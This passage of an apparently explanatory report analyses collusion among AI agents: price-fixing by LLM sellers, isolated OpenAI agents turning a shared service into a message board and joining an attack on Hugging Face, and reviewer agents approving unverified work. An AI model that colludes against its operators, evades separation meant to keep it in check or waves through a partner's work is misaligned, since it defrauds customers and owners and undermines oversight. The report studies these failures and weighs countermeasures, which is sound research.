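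Matching prices do not prove collusion, though. Sellers with identical costs and goods should also reach the same price if they compete fiercely, but that price would be close to 10. Anthropic calls the outcome collusion but gives no margins for either version of the game, so the size of the benefit from removing the channel is unknown.

Hiding sellers' prices from their rivals would make it harder to copy a price or notice a price cut, but buyers have to see prices, and a seller's agent can pose as a buyer. A marketplace operator could also control which sellers buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies this option using economic theory and simulations of learning algorithms. The simplest rule in the paper gives the sellers with the lowest prices more exposure to buyers.

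Suppose four sellers charge the same high price and the platform shows only the cheapest seller, choosing at random if there is a tie. On average, each seller gets a quarter of the cartel's profit. If one seller cuts its price by a penny, buyers see only that seller, and it gets almost all of the profit for that round, about three quarters more than its usual share. If its rivals respond with a price war that leaves nobody any profit, the seller loses its quarter in every later round. By the formula used above for the report seller, staying in the cartel is more profitable if the chance of another round is above 75%, compared with about 54% in Lee's game. The rule makes cheating more tempting, but sellers can still collude if they are patient enough.

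Johnson and colleagues therefore also consider a rule that takes past behaviour into account. A seller that wins exposure by cutting its price keeps an advantage in later rounds, which makes it harder for rivals to punish it. In theory, this can undermine a cartel even if the sellers are infinitely patient. The simulations also suggested that a platform may need a rule of this kind to bring prices down. The drawback is that the platform has to treat sellers unequally, since two with the same price today may get different exposure. Buyers may also see fewer products. The simulated sellers were simple algorithms that learn by trial and error which prices are profitable, so the result still needs to be tested with language models.

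### What separation costs

Idowu and colleagues warned that restricting messages hinders legitimate teamwork, and another of Anthropic's experiments gives some idea of how much. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could look wherever they liked. Another agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, agents working alone each searched an assigned part of the code.

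With the Claude Mythos Preview model, the coordinated team found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the team generated 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while the separate agents generated 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were also outside the core code, where the separate agents were not allowed to search. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

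The lists had only 12 flaws in common, so the separate agents found 9 that the team missed despite its much larger budget. Agents on the forum built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which helped them find more of those kinds. Agents with fixed assignments looked in places that the team passed over. A designer who has the budget for both methods has good reason to use them, and the separate agents' findings also provide an independent check on the team's.

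Cutting contact can have worse effects when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, and the agents flooded the system with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In a different experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another's work. Many of the truces that followed came about because agents left notes apologising, explaining their conflicting instructions and asking for a human to step in. An agent that can't contact its rivals can't end a conflict this way.

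### When isolated agents communicate anyway

Accepting these drawbacks brings protection only if the agents stay separated. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation in most training and evaluation settings, although it let some of them delegate work to others. It also gave the agents access to a shared internal service so they could install software, and they turned the service into a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

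The board affected both what the agents could do and what they were willing to do. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents using attack methods that others had posted, and reasoning that they should continue because their peers were. OpenAI once cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

This deployment was unusual. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for the evaluations involved and was using models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Agents were also unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. But the problem isn't confined to one company. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs that were supposed to be separate.

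Agents can communicate through any place where one can write and another can read, so deleting the messages does not restore the separation that the two-prover check requires. Giving each agent its own copy of the software service would probably have closed this route, but agents that do useful work usually have to share something, such as a codebase or a calendar.

A ban on contact makes violations easier to recognise, because any message between agents is a breach, whatever it says. If agents are allowed to talk, someone has to decide whether a message is teamwork or collusion, and Nakamura and colleagues' human raters did not always agree. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a warning of such a breach. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board,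 but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

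## Does mixing different AI models reduce collusion?

Sellers running on copies of one model can easily settle on the same plan without exchanging messages, because the copies will probably favor the same prices. Mixing models might make this harder, since the sellers may start from different prices or misread each other's moves.

However, sellers may not need to behave alike to collude. One seller could set a high price and hold it while the others settle on prices close to it. If one model tends to lead in this way and another tends to follow, a market containing both could be more collusive than a market containing only one of them.

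There is evidence that similar models settle on the same choice more easily. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that economists had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one question, two players choose separately from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, and score only if they choose the same place. Models from one family, such as several versions of Meta's Llama, matched one another more often than models from a mix of families.

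On some questions, the models tended to pick whichever option came first. A designer might therefore disrupt some shared plans by showing each copy the options in a different order, though nobody has tested this against collusion. The players in these games had no reason to cheat, unlike sellers in a pricing game.

### Four models in eleven markets

Lee tested both arguments in the four-seller pricing game described earlier. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set each model to do as little step-by-step reasoning as its provider allowed. Four markets used one model each, six used two models with two sellers each, and one used all four models. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

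The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
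| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

When all the sellers in a market used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Lee also cites the *Institutional AI* study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

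Of the seven mixed markets Lee tested, only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market. This result is somewhat fragile because none of the seven effects remains significant on the main statistical test after correction for running seven tests, although this market's effect does on a second test. The pattern across the markets is therefore more informative than any single figure.

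Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the same-model markets it combines. An operator is more likely to ask what happens if it replaces some of its current agents with another model. In the table, that effect depends on which model the operator starts with. Replacing two of four Claude sellers with DeepSeek lowers the index from 0.79 to 0.33. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Claude produces the same market, but raises the index from 0.24 to 0.33. Replacing two of four Gemini sellers with DeepSeek makes practically no difference.

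### Why Gemini raised collusion and Claude lowered it

Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average and GPT sellers at 1.87, but both varied a lot. Since the monopoly price is 2.05, most markets began with prices too high even for a cartel, and the sellers spent about 30 rounds bringing them down.

Gemini and Claude then almost stopped reacting to price cuts, lowering their own price in the next round only about a fifth of the time when a rival newly undercut them. The price a market had reached by round 30 therefore tended to last. In markets with Gemini, that price was usually high because Gemini's prices were the highest both at the start and when they settled.

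Claude's effect depended on its partner. In the early rounds, DeepSeek answered 63% of new undercuts with a price cut of its own. When paired with Claude, which started half a unit lower than Gemini, DeepSeek pulled the price down to an average of 1.56 before Claude stopped reacting. When paired with Gemini, DeepSeek ended at 1.82. Claude lowered collusion only in that it failed to hold the high price that four Claude sellers would have held among themselves.

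The combination of Gemini and Claude had the highest index, at 0.92, but customers paid less than in markets with only Gemini. In 4 of the 20 Gemini-only markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which drove away so many customers that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Adding Claude made the cartel more profitable by lowering the average price from 2.29 to 2.08, close to the monopoly price.

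In the markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini led by holding the price up, but DeepSeek profited more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference drew enough customers to DeepSeek for it to capture 87% of the monopoly gain, compared with Gemini's 59%. The gap persisted because Gemini rarely retaliated. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would therefore find DeepSeek rather than the price leader.

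GPT's sellers had the highest average price in the table, 2.62, although their negative index might suggest that they competed hard. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, and in two they fell below cost. The agents' written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. Customers were worse off than under a monopoly, and the sellers earned little.

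GPT sellers also made markets less likely to settle. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. Adding GPT to Claude's markets lowered the index, but some of those runs ended with prices below cost, which few sellers could sustain.

In the fully mixed market, half of the runs ended near the competitive price. This fits the argument that copies collude more easily, because it was the only market in which every seller used a different model. Lee instead attributes the result to the single Gemini seller's three rivals, which opened at lower prices and pulled its price down. One of those rivals never settled on a price. A market with two Gemini sellers, one Claude and one DeepSeek would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

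The experiment used only small models and one set of instructions. Lee expects the ranking of the four to go out of date soon.

### Differences in patience, information, size and learning rule

A provider's name is a poor guide to how its model behaves in a market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) instead varied specific features of the sellers, one at a time. Their game used the same demand formula and mostly had two sellers, which gives a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. The language-model sellers ran on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They ran each market 10 times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

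| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learner, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learner, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |

Patient sellers had instructions to value future profits almost as much as current ones, while impatient sellers had instructions to consider only the current round. In theory, one impatient seller should eliminate the price increase, since the threat of retaliation doesn't deter that seller. In the experiment, one impatient seller roughly halved the increase.

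Hiding past prices from one seller worked about as well, probably because its rival could undercut it with less risk of retaliation.

A difference in size hardly affected the final price. When the researchers paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. They took 458 rounds to converge instead of 195, but ended up at almost the same price as two large models. This is collusion between a leader and a follower, as in the argument against mixing, although here the leader ended up charging slightly less than the follower.

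The last two rows pair a language model with a Q-learner, a much simpler program that learns by trial and error, keeping a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. These pairs never settled within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation through its prices. A simpler explanation may apply to the version that was still learning, which kept experimenting with new prices and could have kept any partner from settling. That doesn't explain the other version, which no longer experimented but had learned only against another Q-learner.

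Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers. Three patient sellers charged 2.00, four charged 1.63 and five charged 1.51. The paper compares all three prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which puts the five-seller market only 3% above competition. But the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers, and the same formula gives about 1.31 for five. Four sellers therefore charged about 23% more than the competitive price, and five charged about 15% more. Collusion became harder with more sellers, but the larger markets were much less competitive than the published percentages suggest.

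The size of these effects also depends on the model. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price. Making one seller impatient reduced the markup to 36%, and hiding past prices from one reduced it to 42%. In both cases, customers still paid far more than in any two-seller DeepSeek market.

### One seller with no regret

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) show mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that a single seller with a different decision rule can break up a cartel. They assume that this seller is a person who sets prices by hand while all the others use AI agents, and that the person follows a "no-regret" strategy.

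A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best fixed price in every round, given what its rivals actually charged. A strategy is no-regret if this amount, averaged over all rounds, shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the rivals do. A seller with such a strategy can't stay in a simple cartel for long. If everyone charges 1.00 in every round, the seller would have earned more by charging 0.99, so its regret keeps growing until it undercuts.

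In the model, production costs nothing, the highest possible price is 1, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Suppose ten sellers collude at a price of 1 and each earns 0.10 a round on average. If the cartel is stable, no seller can expect to earn more by leaving it, so a seller that switches to a no-regret strategy earns at most about 0.10 a round.

That limits how often its rivals can charge high prices. At a fixed price of 0.50, the seller would have earned 0.50 in every round in which all its rivals charged more than that. Since no fixed price could have earned it more than about 0.10 on average, such rounds can make up at most a fifth of the game. Repeating this reasoning for every possible price gives a limit on the average market price:

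average market price ≤ (1 + ln N) / N

Here N is the number of sellers and ln is the natural logarithm. For ten sellers the limit is 0.33, so one switch removes at least two-thirds of the cartel price. The limit is 0.60 for four sellers and 0.85 for two. Collina and colleagues also construct cartels that keep this much of the cartel price, so one no-regret seller is a much better safeguard in a large market than in a small one. If M sellers switch, the limit is M / e^(M−1) however the other sellers behave, which is 0.74 for two and 0.20 for four.

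The price can still stay close to 1 if the seller that switches was the cartel's most profitable member. It can also stay there, in a market of any size, if the remaining agents know who switched and can form a new arrangement around that seller. Language models may well be able to do this, since they read the price history and change their plans in response. The proof assumes identical products, but in Lee's game a slightly cheaper seller wins only some of its rivals' customers.

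### Which difference matters

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins in the German petrol markets mentioned earlier rose only where both local rivals used pricing software. Keppo and colleagues read this as a sign that collusion may need similar sellers. But the study compares stations that use software with stations that don't, so it supports leaving a different kind of decision-maker in the market. It provides little evidence on whether two different pricing programs would compete harder than two copies of the same one.

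The experiments are consistent with this. Gemini and Claude come from different companies, but both stop reacting to undercutting once prices have settled, so together they sustain a high price. The large and small DeepSeek models differ in ability, but both are patient and can see each other's prices. In the markets where collusion weakened, one seller usually had a different objective, less information or a different way of responding to prices. Changing vendors helps if it happens to bring one of these differences, which is probably why Lee's mixed markets varied so much.

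A designer who wants to mix models should therefore test how each candidate behaves in the market in question, especially what price it opens with and how it responds when a rival undercuts it. The tests need to include mixed groups, because a test with four Claude sellers doesn't show how Claude behaves alongside DeepSeek.

The designer can also give agents different objectives without buying a second model, for example by making one impatient. An agent that ignores the future is poorly suited to collusion, but it also has little reason to protect its reputation.

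### Do different models make different mistakes?

Designers also mix models so that the model reviewing code does not share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. The benefit depends on how often the two make mistakes on the same tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

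Using models from different companies helped little. After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies in the first collection, and about 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies, so an operator that picks the two most accurate models may get less independence than it expects.

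Shared mistakes matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers to grade other models, and weaker models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with the strong model counted as correct. The inflation was often greatest for models from the strong model's company.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer evidence gives no sign that the problem has gone away. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and Claude shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently across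 repeated attempts. The sample is too small to say how common this is.

In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about 98.7% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the group knew much more than its majority vote reflected. A single correct answer is also of little use if nobody can tell which one it is.

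Code review has an advantage here, because a reviewer can often prove that a change is faulty, for example by writing a test that the program fails. One such objection is enough to stop the change, even if every other reviewer has approved it. A second model is therefore likely to add more by looking for objections that others can verify than by casting another vote. It is uncertain how much more, because these studies measured how often models gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, not how often they missed the same faults in code.

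## Does replacing or rotating partners end collusion?

An operator can keep the same models but regularly rotate agents to new partners, or replace one member of a suspicious pair with a new agent that has no memory of the earlier interaction. Colluders can then no longer count on meeting again, which should make betraying each other more tempting.

### How quickly pairs have to change

Suppose two agents review each other's code, and each earns 3 points a round by letting the other's faulty changes through. An agent that reports its partner's fault while its own goes unnoticed earns 5 points in that round, because it also gets credit for the discovery. The partner then reviews honestly for as long as the two stay together, and honest review earns each of them 1 point a round.

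Let r be the chance that the pair stays together for another round. Let d be the discount factor, which is how much an agent values next round's earnings relative to this round's. Assume also that new pairs start clean, so a cheat and a loyal colluder can expect the same from their next partner. Whatever happens after the pair splits up then makes no difference to the choice. Betrayal gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round that the pair would have spent together. Loyalty is therefore worthwhile only if

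2 ≤ 2 × (d × r) / (1 − d × r), or more simply d × r ≥ 0.5

This is the report seller's condition from earlier, with d × r in place of δ. If d is 0.9, pairs can collude only if r is at least about 0.56, which means they last at least 2.25 rounds on average. An operator that splits pairs up about every ten rounds would not deter these agents. It could rotate less patient agents more slowly. If d is 0.6, pairs can collude only if they last at least six rounds on average.

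The calculation assumes that agents can't tell when their pair will end. If they know the date, neither has anything to lose by cheating the other in the last round. Loyalty in the second-to-last round therefore earns nothing either, and in theory the collusion unravels back to the first round.

### When the whole group enforces the deal

Collusion can survive much faster rotation if agents betrayed by one partner punish later partners for it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation among changing partners even if each member knows only what has happened to it. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) found that this cooperation doesn't require extreme patience and can withstand occasional mistakes. Both papers are about cooperation in general, but the argument also applies to a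 group that cooperates against its operator.

Suppose four agents, A to D, meet in new random pairs every round and can't recognise one another. Each agent colludes until a partner cheats it, then cheats every partner it meets after that.

Suppose A cheats B in the first round. From the second round on, both A and B cheat. They have a one-in-three chance of meeting each other, in which case the cheating doesn't spread that round. Otherwise one of them meets C and the other meets D, and C and D then start cheating too. After that, nobody colludes and everyone earns 1 a round. A has gained twice from cheating, once against B and once against C or D, but has lost all its future income from collusion.

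*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) gives formulas for how much a cheat can expect to earn while the breakdown spreads. With the payoffs above, the formulas imply that four agents can sustain collusion if d is at least about 0.69, and six agents if d is at least about 0.74. If collusion depended on each pair separately, four randomly matched agents could never sustain it, because r would be one third and d × r could not reach 0.5.

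B cheats an innocent partner, even though this helps destroy a profitable arrangement, because it knows the breakdown has started and that continuing to collude could only slow it down. By colluding, B would also give up the gain from cheating and risk being cheated again. In a large group, slowing the breakdown is worth more, so victims will start cheating too only if they lose a lot when cheated. One solution is to use a public signal to restart collusion occasionally. Camera and Gioffré show that this makes victims more willing to punish, but it also makes the first betrayal more tempting because the punishment no longer lasts forever.

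They also show that collusion is easier to sustain if agents can see what happens in other pairs, because a betrayal then spreads faster. Kandori's second result is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if agents carry suitable labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that change according to how they behave. A public record of who approved whose changes could therefore help agents keep colluding when their partners are rotated.

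The operator can also use contagion to break up collusion, because a colluder sees an agent that always reviews honestly as a cheat. If colluders follow the simple rule and can't recognise one another, a single honest agent in the rotation is enough to start the breakdown. Rotation is therefore worth combining with screening, since the operator needs to find only one agent that reliably refuses to collude.

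### Rotating officials in the laboratory

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts at risk of corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with a bribery game in which some participants played firms and others public officials. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and an official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A manipulated decision also cost each of the other 16 people in the session 3 talers. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to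 stop playing.

If a firm paid a bribe of 6 and the official manipulated the decision, both ended up with 48 talers. But the official could have kept the bribe, decided honestly and earned 54. In a single round, the firm therefore has no reason to expect anything for its bribe, but over many rounds it can stop paying an official who takes the money and decides honestly.

Abbink compared 54 people who were randomly re-paired by software every round with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment on the same game. Rotation cut the average bribe offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65 and the share of manipulated decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who received a bribe were also less likely to return the favour. The differences in offers and manipulated decisions were statistically significant, though the tests were one-sided.

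Later experiments had broadly similar results. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in China and Germany reciprocated bribes less often when they dealt with strangers, and that German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

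This is good evidence that rotation weakens corrupt relationships between people, but rotation doesn't eliminate corruption. Abbink's participants still manipulated about one decision in seven, even though theory predicts none among selfish strangers who meet only once. They also couldn't recognise their partners or see what happened in other pairs, so it would have been hard for a group norm to develop. Officials in a real office have more opportunity to learn which firms pay bribes. Rotation also has drawbacks that the experiment left out, such as having to train people for new posts and losing their experience of the old ones.

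### Pricing algorithms with an unfamiliar rival

Early experiments with software were also encouraging. Q-learners, the trial-and-error pricing programs described earlier, can learn to collude after very long training against the same rival. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum and Zahn tested such programs outside their training environment. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices tended to fall to the competitive level.

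A Q-learner's table of profitable prices reflects how its training partner responded. A new rival responds differently, so the table no longer works. The Q-learner has learned to collude only with one particular partner, which roughly fits the assumption that new pairs start without colluding.

Eschenbaum and Zahn also found that collusion returned if the programs kept learning, but only in the environment where they were then operating. Earlier studies found that this took roughly 40,000 rounds, according to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026). That is more than four years for sellers that change prices every hour, but four weeks for sellers that change them every minute.

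Luo and colleagues also tested language-model agents that began with a history of earlier play. Agents with a more collusive history tended to continue or resume colluding, even after a rival had exploited them. So a language model may carry more of its past into a new partnership than a Q-learner does. However, agents in *CoopEval* cooperated less when their partners kept changing. Neither experiment tested what happens when an operator replaces one member of a pair that is already colluding.

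### Replacing a colluding language model

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) did test this, using a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents repeatedly check each other's work. In each episode, each agent examines a short program and reports whether it contains a bug. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's report. Agents may accept only after reading the complete log of their partner's work. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so the only way to follow the rule is to reject.

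The reward, however, favors accepting a partner's work. An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges the agent's work correctly. Because most of the work is sound, accepting it usually earns points. An agent that rejects sound work is also told that its verdict was wrong. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

Each pair played with rewards until it had colluded twice. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed from it several times, making a different change each time. The comparisons are unusually clean because every change starts from the same history. The experiment used three models, with 15 saved histories for each, and 1,325 runs in total.

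The table shows how often both agents accepted after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
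| Both replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that never received one never colluded, but collusion could continue without it. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had ended but that it should "still follow protocol", and then accepted the summary. It seems to have come to see accepting summaries as normal procedure.

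When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent, the newcomer rejected every time, so the new pair never colluded. But the old colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference. An operator who looked only for joint acceptance would have missed that one of the two checkers was still breaking the rule.

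The newcomer moved both models' old colluders part of the way back towards following the rule. With their former partners, GPT-6-Luna's old colluders had accepted 88% of the time and Gemini's 100%.

With the reward still on, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Cahyono counted collusion as re-formed once the new pair had accepted each other's work twice. With GPT-6-Luna, pairs of an old colluder and a newcomer met this threshold within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs met it in all 15 runs in both cases, so the old colluder could not raise the rate.

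The old colluder speeds up collusion mainly because it already accepts, so only the newcomer has to learn to. Gemini was the only model where newcomers clearly accepted more often than agents in completely new pairs.

Bringing in a different model didn't prevent collusion from re-forming. Across the six combinations of different models, it re-formed in 69 of 90 runs, while pairs in which both agents were new colluded in 38 of 90. The rate also depended on which model the newcomer was. When a DeepSeek agent joined a Gemini colluder, collusion re-formed in all 15 runs, but when a GPT-6-Luna agent joined one, it re-formed in only 7 of 15.

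### Memory, penalties and a rule that agents can follow

If old colluders carry the behaviour in their memory, deleting that memory should end it. Replacing both agents has the same effect as deleting all of their memory, and it ended collusion in every history once the reward had stopped. Deleting only part of the memory was much less reliable.

| Part deleted when the reward stops | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
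|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

Deleting only the messages would therefore stop GPT-6-Luna from colluding but have no effect on DeepSeek. A small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that this model's collusion depends on remembering the rewarded episodes. When agents could remember only the last five episodes, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and it had stopped after five episodes. With full memory, it continued at 72% for all ten episodes.

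Deleting an agent's memory also makes it forget which partners were honest and anything useful it has learned about the job. If collusion is still rewarded, new collusion can form quickly, as it did in every fresh DeepSeek pair.

Cahyono also tried a penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance while the reward continued. The penalty had no significant effect without an explanation. When a message named the violation, collusion fell from 83% to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. These results are weak evidence against penalties in general. An agent earned 10 points for correctly accepting sound work, so the penalty only cancelled that gain and made accepting and rejecting worth the same number of points. A larger penalty might have worked better.

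In the last main test, Cahyono removed the message limit, so agents could send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. Colluders accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek, and in 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents without memory accepted none. Cahyono concludes that removing the cause of collusion ends it at once.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it measured only whether agents accepted faulty work, not whether they still accepted sound work without reading the log. Even before the repair, GPT-6-Luna's colluders rarely accepted work they knew to be doubtful. In a separate test where the partner admitted that two of its tests had failed and asked for a favour, they accepted its wrong answer in only 2 of 27 cases. They also never lied to an auditor to protect a partner, although the partner lost 10 points when they told the truth. They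 had apparently learned little more than that a summary was good enough.

### Why new pairs don't start clean

In Cahyono's game, each agent had changed how it applied the rule, and it kept that change with its next partner. The case for rotation assumes instead that collusion belongs to the relationship and ends when the partners separate. The contagion argument doesn't fit these agents either. Under that argument, a colluder would stop colluding once a partner refused, but most of these agents kept accepting the newcomer's work while the newcomer repeatedly rejected theirs.

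The agents also had little reason to betray each other. While the reward was on, an agent that accepted sound work earned its 10 points whether or not its partner also accepted. A price cartel, by contrast, depends on the threat of retaliation. Rotating partners weakens that threat, but it can't break up an arrangement like the agents', which never depended on retaliation.

Cahyono's results therefore don't show that rotation would fail against a cartel. A pilot hints at what might happen, using a two-seller pricing game in which three pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents had learned to collude. When both sellers stayed, they kept their prices in the collusive range in all 30 periods. After Cahyono replaced one seller, the pairs kept their prices in that range in only 9 of 30. But the new sellers started above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller ended the coordination without helping customers.

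In another pilot, based on the auction market described earlier, sellers with wiped memories read the public trade record and matched the last price. That price was rarely collusive, but agents in a cartel could use such a record to continue their predecessors' collusion.

### How far the results reach

The main results come from one game with a rule that nobody can follow. Accepting a good summary is a reasonable way to cope with such a rule, so many people would hesitate to call it collusion. Agents that know they are harming someone might behave differently after a partner swap. Cahyono also kept only pairs that started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily.

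A smaller test on database questions, with five GPT-6-Luna histories, confirmed only some of the findings. The old colluder again kept accepting after a swap, in 25 of 50 verdicts. But telling the agents that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% in the main game.

Cahyono replaced one partner once, but an operator rotating a pool of agents would replace partners repeatedly. A single colluder might speed up collusion with one newcomer after another while the reward is on. With the reward off, a series of partners that refuse might gradually bring the colluder back to following the rule, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini moved partway back after one swap. An experiment could test both possibilities by moving one old colluder through a pool of new agents and recording what each new agent does after the colluder leaves.

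## What stops a checker from making a deal with the agent it checks?

A reviewer that finds a flaw in another agent's code may gain more by staying silent than by reporting it. The agent that wrote the code could promise to approve the reviewer's next change in return. Both would then earn credit, and the project's owner would be left with the flaw. Economists have studied such side deals since the 1980s, mostly those involving foremen, auditors and regulators. Their models show how much an owner has to pay a checker to keep it honest, and how the choice of checker affects that amount.

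### When a supervisor is useless

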